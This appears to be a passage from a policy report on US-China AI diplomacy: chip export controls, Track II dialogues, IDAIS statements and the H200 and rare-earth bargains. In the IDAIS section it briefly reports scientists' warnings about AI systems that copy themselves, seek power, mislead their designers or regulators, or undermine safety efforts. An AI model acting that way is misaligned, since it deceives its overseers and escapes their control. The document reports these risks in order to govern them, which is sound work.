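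Cai argues that the controls raise costs in the short term and encourage Chinese companies to replace American products over the medium term. They lead to a real advance only if China also invests in basic research, applications and an international base of users. If Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work or make poor substitutes, "external pressure may instead entrench the technology gap". Cai evidently thinks the controls still matter, so on her account the United States still has some leverage.

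Cai nevertheless leaves chips out of her proposals for cooperation. She doesn't expect advanced chips, training data or the core capabilities of models to become a focus of cooperation soon. She looks for subjects that don't require either country to reveal its most sensitive technology, such as common methods for testing models and agreed limits on AI-enabled attacks against hospitals and power grids. A compute limit would not meet that condition if it required inspectors to see what a country's largest chip clusters were doing.

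Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue argue in a 2025 academic article, *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, that American sanctions on China have become more systematic, but they still see considerable room for cooperation on safety, technical standards and stopping the spread of AI weapons. They recommend different rules for different fields, with closer cooperation on studying risks and a focus on crisis management in security matters.

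Some Chinese authors combine proposals for restraint with calls for China to build up its own strength. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) urge China to greatly improve its AI-enabled fighting ability and to promote global rules for AI weapons. This combination resembles Beijing's approach to nuclear arms talks.

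### Slowing down as a form of containment

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on leading AI companies to slow down improvements to their models. He also supported continued chip controls on China, and proposed that the United States and other countries try to bring China under similar restrictions on the pace of development. His proposal was mostly addressed to companies and didn't include a compute cap, but Chinese analysts' reactions to it are the closest thing in print to an argument that a compute limit would lock in China's lag.

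*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted several Chinese scholars and policy advisers. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the US companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan's China Institute argued that stricter testing and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who could afford the costs. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics thought the slowdown proposals were meant to preserve the American advantage.

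Telecoms analyst Ma Jihua was blunter in Qi Xijia's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), another Global Times article. He said that a front-runner whose lead is shrinking wants its rivals to slow down, and predicted that no company would do so.

These reactions support part of the foreclosure claim. Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, so the analysts could easily present the slowdown as another way of holding China back. A government that proposed a compute limit while tightening its controls could expect the same response. This evidence is limited because Global Times chose whom to quote, and the analysts were responding to a package in which China would slow down and still be denied chips, not to a limit that came with access to chips. Some Americans were just as suspicious. David Sacks, a former White House AI official,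 also accused the companies of trying to capture their regulators.

Senior Chinese scientists have rejected a slowdown in AI research for reasons largely unrelated to chips. Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as telling a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said the pace should depend on evidence and market forces. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules but encourages innovation. *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (International Business Times, 2026) likewise says Chinese researchers prefer targeted safeguards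 to a slowdown.

If that is their main objection, lifting the chip controls wouldn't overcome it. A scientist who thinks AI development should come first would oppose a low compute cap whether or not Nvidia could sell to China.

Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and moderated the panel, was more cautious. He warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it. This is a problem for Gao's approach, because a rule triggered by dangerous behaviour may take effect too late. People often cite the same concern to argue for limits on training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins, but Faisal doesn't report Xue drawing that conclusion.

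*'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports another reason for not slowing down. Eric Xu, Huawei's chairman, thinks Chinese companies can't yet see the risks that American companies describe, and should build faster. Huawei sells AI chips, so he has a commercial interest in more construction. But if he is right that developers notice these dangers only at the frontier, chip controls that keep Chinese companies behind would also delay when those companies see a reason for limits.

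In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that rapidly self-improving AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

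### What China might want in return

The writers differ most clearly on how the chip controls affect talks about AI.

| Writer | Role of the chip controls | What they want from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Irritant | No new restrictions just before talks |
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | Not discussed | Cooperation on less sensitive subjects first |
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | Separate matter for now | Reciprocal exchanges on safety |
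| Fudan research assistants | Test of sincerity | Fair market access and reliable supply |
| Global Times analysts | Part of a strategy of containment | No specific request |

None of these texts makes lifting the controls a precondition for safety talks. They also don't propose that China accept a limit on compute in return for chips, so they don't directly support the leverage claim.

They also don't say whether a cap should be equal or proportional. The Global Times analysts would presumably reject a proportional cap, since they complain that American proposals would make the current US lead permanent. Cai's principle of reciprocity suggests that she would too. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, she wrote in May that China wouldn't accept "being folded passively into risk-assessment, technology-review or compliance frameworks" that the United States had defined alone. She was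 writing about safety exchanges, but the same objection would apply to an inspection system that Washington designed. The objection would be weaker if Chinese inspectors had equal access to American data centres.

Cai and Sun Chenghao might also object to a limit agreed only between Washington and Beijing. Cai wants developing countries to have a say in global AI rules, and Sun says cooperation shouldn't create a "G2" in which two powers decide for everyone. They might still accept a bilateral agreement as a first step, which is how Sun sees the statement on nuclear weapons.

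The reasons these scholars don't discuss compute limits are unclear. They may see no realistic prospect of such limits, since neither government has proposed them. They may also prefer not to argue against the Chinese government's 2025 action plan, which calls for building data centres faster. A scholar who privately favoured a compute cap would have good reason to raise it first in a closed meeting.

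## What unofficial (Track II) dialogues have produced

American and Chinese experts have met regularly since 2019 in Track II dialogues to discuss AI risks without committing their governments. Chinese participants have signed public statements endorsing several measures a compute agreement would need, such as registering large training runs and developing ways to verify them. None of these statements proposes a compute cap or a training-run limit. Participants haven't reported anyone offering chips in return for either, although they keep most of their discussions private.

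### How a Track II dialogue works

An institution in each country typically chooses a team of scholars, scientists and former officials, and private donors pay for the meetings. The best-documented dialogue on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS, the Tsinghua University think tank that published the June 2026 essays. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, the two teams meet in neutral countries. The money comes from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest.

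Chris Meserole helped set up the dialogue while he was at Brookings. In the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), he said that the participants agreed at the start to stay out of public view and published nothing for a few years. He thought this took pressure off the discussions, and that dinners and private conversations helped people trust each other. Some other meetings use the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

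A dialogue's ideas must then reach people in office to have any effect. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies", so they rely on outsiders to look for policies that both countries might accept. Governments can adopt the ideas they like, he said, and have "total deniability" about the rest.

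Deniability could help in a bargain over chips and compute. If Beijing would look weak by offering inspections in return for Nvidia chips, a retired Chinese diplomat could ask an American counterpart whether Washington might be interested, and both governments could ignore the conversation if it went badly. The Brookings dialogue has had people suited to this role. According to the South China Morning Post, its early leaders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US general who was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, who later led the American team, had run policy at the Pentagon under President Biden.

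Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said he had encountered scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it. Edelman replied that such talks can hope to contribute better ideas but can't claim better access than official talks.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a security forum that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. Meserole said the organisers worried that the two countries would build up military AI without understanding each other's intentions. The organisers began with just two countries because they thought norms against nuclear proliferation had started between the superpowers and then spread.

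At first the experts talked mainly about weapons, including how AI systems identify targets, what data developers train them on, and whether they can comply with international law. Each side also wrote memos on how AI systems could fail. Meserole considered these some of the most useful documents, because a country that thinks its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners itself. Governments have less reason to hide their views on these dangers than to hide the strength of their own AI, so this kind of private information can be shared fairly well through Track II.

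The teams also played war games, which Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, helped design. In one type of scenario, an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident during a conventional war. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that players couldn't tell which country was responsible. Chinese and American players were sometimes on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned something about each side's fears from how their proposals differed.

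The dialogue's best-known publications are its glossaries. Each team compiled its own definitions, because the teams wanted to understand what the other meant more than to agree on a common text. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Xiao Qian of CISS said the teams were encouraged by the five main nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. According to Xiao and colleagues, by June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds and published three terminology reports, and each side had released its own research reports. Members of both delegations also wrote about military AI for Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

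A compute agreement would also need shared definitions, because negotiators would have to agree on what an AI chip and a training run are before they could count either. The first six glossary terms are all about military systems, so they don't help much here. A compute glossary that took ten years would probably come too late to be useful.

Since then the experts have broadened their discussions to include loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological risks. In January 2025 the Chinese participants seemed to Hass more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence. Lu Chuanying said he didn't believe current methods would lead to it, while Xiao described a fierce debate among Chinese experts. A government that shared Lu's view would see little reason to limit training runs for fear of losing control, with or without chip controls.

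### Did the dialogue lead to the Biden–Xi statement?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and CISS teams had already reached this conclusion, and Brookings had published it seven months earlier. Kahl said the teams were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest gave the glossary credit for the agreement.

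The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the decision. Any influence was more likely in Beijing, because the United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American participants were still waiting for similar documents from China. Scholars at CISS could have told Chinese officials what Americans meant by human control, which would have made the principle easier to accept. But neither Kahl nor Forrest cited an official who said that the dialogue had affected the decision.

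The statement also required little of either government, whereas a compute limit would require both to give up something they want. So even if the dialogue succeeded on nuclear weapons, that is weak evidence that Track II could produce a compute agreement.

### What participants say about export controls

Xiao has been the most direct about how US restrictions affect the talks. At a panel in January 2025, she said that "the more sanctions coming out", the harder it sometimes became to hold the dialogue, but that the teams kept working. The American panellists spoke of geopolitical tension and low trust without mentioning the chip controls. Edelman also attributed the difficulties to the wider US–China relationship.

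Political tension seems to have affected what the teams could achieve. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions "progressed haltingly" between 2019 and 2024 as strategic differences grew. Dong Ting of CISS recalled that when substantive talks became difficult, the work on terminology still gave the two sides common ground. The export controls were part of this tension, but their effect is hard to separate from that of tension over Taiwan or of the pandemic, which forced the teams to meet online.

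The teams do not appear to have met less often as the controls tightened. They had held nine rounds by February 2024 and held five more by June 2026, about one every six months in both periods. During that time the official AI dialogue met once, in May 2024, and then lapsed. Hass describes the unofficial talks as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others suddenly becoming more productive.

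Other dialogues have discussed chips openly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a US non-profit, holds a yearly Track II dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials and industry experts discussed semiconductors and AI in Washington in October 2024 and again in Beijing a year later, according to the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* from each meeting (both 2025). Experts from the two countries can therefore talk about chips and AI in the same meeting, though this doesn't show that anyone linked chip sales to AI safety.

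CISS also held a dialogue in 2025 with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie fellow, described three views within the US government on AI exports, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). His account could help a Chinese adviser judge whether the controls are likely to last. If Washington is divided, an offer to relax them is more plausible, but so is a later decision to tighten them again.

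Nobody in these published accounts proposes trading chips for a compute limit. That is weak evidence that nobody has discussed such a trade, because participants would have good reason to keep the discussion private.

### What the scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have dealt more directly with compute. At each meeting, leading computer scientists and policy experts from China, the United States and other countries agree on a public statement. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley have signed all five statements. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, a year after the first chip rule and within weeks of the second.

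At Ditchley the scientists asked governments to require registration of "models above a certain capability threshold" and to "monitor large-scale data centers". They also wanted any AI system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately. The statement, IDAIS (2023), presented these as domestic rules, so each government would watch only the companies in its own country. Such rules would still help prepare for an international agreement, because a government can't declare its data centres to a rival if it doesn't know where they are.

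The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, added compute. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for "domestic registration for AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds". It didn't suggest a number of FLOP. It also listed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
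- take actions to increase its own power unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The signatories included Fu Ying; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

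The Beijing statement also proposed that countries get access to global markets only if an international audit showed that their domestic rules met common standards. This is fairly close to the bargain that supporters of the leverage claim have in mind, in which China accepts inspection in return for something it wants to buy. The Fudan commentary on the May 2026 summit objected to "conditional approval" of chip sales. Chinese negotiators might find the Beijing proposal easier to accept, because it would apply the same condition to every country and Washington would not be the judge.

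The scientists avoided taking a position on the chip controls. They asked for measures to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading while "ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI technologies". Supporters of the controls could agree with the first aim and Chinese critics with the second.

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, came closest to a compute agreement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed research on ways for states to verify each other's safety claims, including "declarations of significant training runs". Possible methods included audits, software records and "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips". In the longer term, the scientists wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. Enforcing such a regime might require a training-run limit, although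 the statement didn't say so.

Fu Ying signed again in Venice, as did Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the result the group's "most substantive consensus so far". The Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, publishes Noema, but the description is fair with respect to verification.

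The Venice statement asked governments to keep AI safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities. That would be quite easy for testing methods but much harder for a compute limit, because compute is one of the main things the US and China are competing over.

At their July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the scientists focused on AI systems that deceive people. They called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Checking these red lines would mainly require testing how a model behaves, rather than measuring the computation used to train it. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the tone as more urgent than in earlier statements, because the scientists now warned that some existing systems could undermine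 their creators' safety efforts. Hinton and Fu Ying signed this statement too, as did Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, dealt with criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), proposes thresholds for a model's cyberattack abilities that would "trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release". It also proposes that governments and developers write these thresholds into a legal compact, and says that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It doesn't mention limits on compute, data centres or declarations of training runs. Zhang Ya-Qin, another Tsinghua professor, signed with Yao, Bengio,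 Russell and others, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

The scientists therefore paid more attention to compute up to September 2024 and less after that. The chip controls don't explain this change well, because the Venice statement came after two major rounds of restrictions, while the London meeting took place three months after Washington eased its policy on H200 sales. New evidence of deception by AI models and their growing ability to find software flaws seem more likely reasons. If so, the scientists may return to compute when they next discuss how to control the most powerful models.

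The proposals in Beijing and Venice resemble the least demanding kind of agreement, in which governments disclose large training runs but don't limit them. Even this would be a significant step for China, because some of its companies obtained chips in breach of US rules. The statements don't address that problem or suggest an amnesty.

### Meetings with AI companies

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarised a January 2024 Financial Times report. The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, organised the meetings, and the governments knew about them. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and companies such as ByteDance,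 Tencent and Baidu didn't take part, according to The Asia Business Daily.

American developers could therefore tell the Chinese side what their companies might accept, but nobody from China's largest AI companies was there to do the same. A compute cap would affect those companies directly, and inspectors would need their help.

Chinese industry has been somewhat more involved since then. Senior staff from ByteDance and Zhipu signed the 2024 Beijing statement, and a co-founder of the developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. In May 2026, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute appeared on the Tsinghua CISS podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), which discussed what companies could contribute to Track II. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from another scientific exchange that month, lists Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications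 Technology alongside researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Some groups are preparing for AI emergencies. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, held a workshop in July 2025 on early warning and crisis coordination. Carnegie, CISS and researchers at Oxford were among the co-hosts. Governments could adopt a crisis channel without limiting their compute or settling the dispute over chips, so it is a more realistic short-term aim than a compute agreement. It might also build some of the trust that such an agreement would need.

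### Who takes part, and who can't

People who worry about AI are more likely to attend a meeting about its dangers and to sign the resulting statement. At Ditchley the scientists agreed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", which many of their colleagues would not sign. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, has rejected calls to slow AI research. A Chinese signature on an IDAIS statement shows that a prominent expert can publicly support it, but not that most Chinese experts or officials do.

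Signatures from Fu Ying and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology are more informative, because people that close to the government would probably avoid endorsing something it strongly opposed. But Beijing risks little by letting them support verification in principle, since nobody has asked China to open a particular data centre to inspection.

Xu and Sun (2024) wrote in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that the participants in Track II talks were mostly foreign-policy and military specialists, with few technical or industry experts. Such a group might agree that both countries should report large training runs but not know whether either could detect a false report from the other.

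US restrictions may also have kept some Chinese institutions away. People from Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed both of the 2024 statements. In early 2025, the US government added both organisations to its Entity List, which requires companies to obtain a licence before sending them American technology. Nobody from either organisation appears among the signatories of the Shanghai statement that July. The listing doesn't bar anyone from meetings, and the organisers may have invited different people. Still, such absences matter because some of the listed institutions employ the engineers who would have to carry out a compute agreement.

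Export rules can also restrict what people say at a meeting. An American engineer would generally need a licence to share unpublished details of an advanced chip's design with a Chinese colleague, although published research is exempt. The Venice scientists wanted international teams to develop and test verification methods together, including for chips. Such teams could discuss general principles, but joint work on real hardware might require a licence. This partly supports the foreclosure claim, because the controls could slow the research that a verifiable agreement depends on. Washington could solve the problem by issuing licences for that research.

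Governments also have secrets to protect. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, warned that participants might unintentionally reveal how capable their country's AI was. Travel may be another difficulty. The Brookings teams meet in third countries, and none of the five IDAIS meetings has been in the United States. But the National Committee brought a Chinese delegation to Washington in 2024, so meeting there was possible, at least for a dialogue about business.

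### Which ideas reached governments

Scientists have presented several of their proposals directly to Chinese officials. After the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they discussed the red lines with senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. They met senior officials again after the Shanghai meeting. Hinton separately met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies. The official account of their meeting included general remarks about balancing development with safety, but no mention of particular risks or compute.

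There are some signs that the dialogues have influenced Chinese institutions. In 2025 a group of organisations set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. A Chinese official later confirmed that it had government support. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits "an internationally connected group of policy entrepreneurs" within China with developing it. The same year, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks. It covers self-replication, cyberattacks, deception and help with biological or chemical weapons, a list similar to the Beijing red lines. People from both organisations had taken part in IDAIS, but Western companies were also using similar lists by then.

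China could take these domestic measures without an agreement with the United States. They would make it easier for Chinese officials to understand a proposal about dangerous models, but they aren't evidence that Beijing would accept foreign inspectors or a limit on its computing power.

The idea of registering training runs by compute originated outside Track II. On 30 October 2023, the day before the Ditchley statement, President Biden signed an executive order on reporting large training runs. The Beijing scientists later endorsed a general version of the US rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so Washington moved away from the idea after prominent Chinese experts had supported it.

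The talks may also have helped the two governments start discussing AI officially. An article in China-US Focus credits Track II with "laying an important foundation" for the official dialogue. Brookings said in 2024 that its teams had worked discreetly, in part to help the governments gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. These accounts are plausible, but both sources are sympathetic to dialogue, and the governments had other reasons to talk about AI, which was becoming more powerful every year.

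These groups' access to the Trump administration is less clear. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass worked on China policy under President Obama. IDAIS's summaries of its meetings from 2023 to 2025 mention senior Chinese officials twice but mention no comparable meeting with senior American officials. The scientists who want to verify training runs may therefore have explained their case better in Beijing than in Washington, which controls the chips that China would probably ask for in return.

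## What the two governments have traded: chips, licences and rare earths

Since April 2025 the US government has twice reversed a ban on selling an Nvidia chip to China, and in November 2025 the two governments suspended export controls against each other. So the US is willing to bargain over at least some of its controls. But China has let in only a small share of the chips on offer, and neither government is known to have asked for a limit on AI in return.

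### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had slowed the chip down for the Chinese market, but it has fast memory, which helps when running models at scale. Nvidia put the cost of the ban at $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that thought the ban went too far.

In July the administration changed its mind about the H20, a chip it had restricted three months earlier. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said it had made the H20 part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. If he was right, the US allowed H20 sales in exchange for rare earths.

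Beijing then made little use of the concession. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Yang (2025) finds it ironic that Beijing condemned the controls for years and then acted against Nvidia. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the ban gave China "exactly what China wanted", because its government would rather companies bought domestic chips, even worse ones. That is hard to reconcile with Beijing's years of demands to lift the controls. Perhaps Beijing wanted its companies to be able to buy American chips when domestic ones ran short, without coming to rely on American supply.

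### The H200 licences

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to release the H200, a much better offer than the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, estimates that it is about six times as powerful. Trump allowed the sales in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, as JD Supra recounts. The deal did not require China to change its policies.

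The January 2026 rule on exports to China covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. For each product, exports to China can't exceed half of sales to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or use factory capacity that would have served them. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and keep the chips away from military and intelligence users.

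The chips must also pass through an independent laboratory in the United States. Because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, this requirement lets the US government collect a 25% tariff when they enter the country. Exporters can't easily avoid the tariff, because shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

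Even with these conditions, China could buy a large number of chips. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, estimated that it could buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories would make that year. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, put the cap at around 1 million H200s, and potentially another 1 million older H100s. He calculated that 1 million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250%, compared with using only domestic chips.

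McGuire called the policy incoherent. The conditions would block most sales if officials applied them strictly and protect nothing if applied loosely, because the Commerce Department has few ways to prove a certificate false. Tang and Tran also expected the terms to be hard to audit once the chips were in China. A compute agreement that supplied China with chips with conditions on their use would face the same difficulty unless China agreed to inspections.

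### Why so few licensed chips arrived

By mid-January David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). David Feith, a former US official now at the Hudson Institute, said in his Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), that China hadn't received any H200s by April.

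By May, Washington had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reports of the limit per company range from 75,000 to 100,000 chips. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). American reluctance is unlikely to be the main reason, since Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information).

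China's import restrictions were the main obstacle. Early in 2026, Beijing was reportedly approving some imports only if companies also bought domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should give priority to Chinese chips for running models (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

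ByteDance and Tencent received the first Nvidia H200 chips in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips in mid-September.

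Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of what the approved companies could buy. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. At the same price, those would be worth $18 billion, so most of them can't be part of that quarter's sales. Chinese customers may not have paid for them yet, or the estimate may be too high.

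Nvidia stopped shipping soon afterwards. It gave no reason, although its chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies want more chips than their government lets in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. But the Chinese government, not these companies, would sign a compute agreement, and it has been willing to leave them short of chips.

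Feith suggests several possible reasons for Beijing's refusal of the H200. Chinese officials may want to push developers towards Huawei's chips, in which case an offer of H200s is worth little in a negotiation. They may be refusing the H200 as a bargaining tactic to get Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation. Or Chinese companies may be getting better chips by smuggling them, renting them abroad or buying them through foreign subsidiaries. The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers a rough test of this last explanation. If Beijing lets in many more H200s once Chinese companies find it harder to rent chips abroad, those sources were probably an important reason for its refusal.

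### The affiliates rule and rare earths

The clearest exchange of one control for another took place in autumn 2025. On 29 September the United States put its "affiliates rule" into effect, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). The rule extended the Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by companies on the list. Before that, a Chinese company on the list could buy American technology through a subsidiary that wasn't.

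On 9 October China greatly expanded its own export controls on rare earths, which it had introduced that April. It also added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month. Under the terms published in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November. A law firm's client alert, *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, describes the American suspension as "in return for" the Chinese one. Feith, who supported the rule, says the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. On either account, Chinese pressure led the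 United States to suspend an export control within six weeks.

But both measures were so new that suspending them mostly returned the two countries to their positions in early September. The deal also did not change the performance thresholds for AI chips. The affiliates rule governed who could buy American technology in general, though it would have affected some chip buyers.

In the rest of the deal, China promised to buy soybeans, restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl and end its investigations of US semiconductor companies. The United States cut its fentanyl tariffs by 10 percentage points. The White House listed no AI chip licences or commitments on AI safety. Reuters has since called the H200 arrangement a negotiated licensing agreement between the two governments, so the two governments may have settled it separately or in private.

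The exchange is still in force. On 23 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027 instead of ending in November, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) formally extended the suspension of the US affiliates rule. China extended the pause on its October controls to the same date. It also extended its suspension of restrictions on 16 US entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

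China extended the suspension of one of its export bans even after the United States announced the remote-access rule. On 24 November, days after promising countermeasures, the Commerce Ministry said its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would stay suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use these materials. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, called the decision a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

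Beijing therefore kept the minerals truce in place after a new chip restriction, at least for the first week. But it kept the extension short, and it still bans sales to US military users. The White House exaggerated in 2025 when it claimed that China was effectively eliminating its controls on critical minerals.

### Why trade terms are not safety terms

The minerals truce shows that the two governments can agree to relax export controls on each other and keep to the deal for a year. A compute limit would be much harder to sustain. American manufacturers know within weeks if rare earths stop arriving, and Chinese companies know if Washington refuses them licences. Each government can then restore its own controls. Neither would detect a hidden training run as easily, and the other might already have the model by then.

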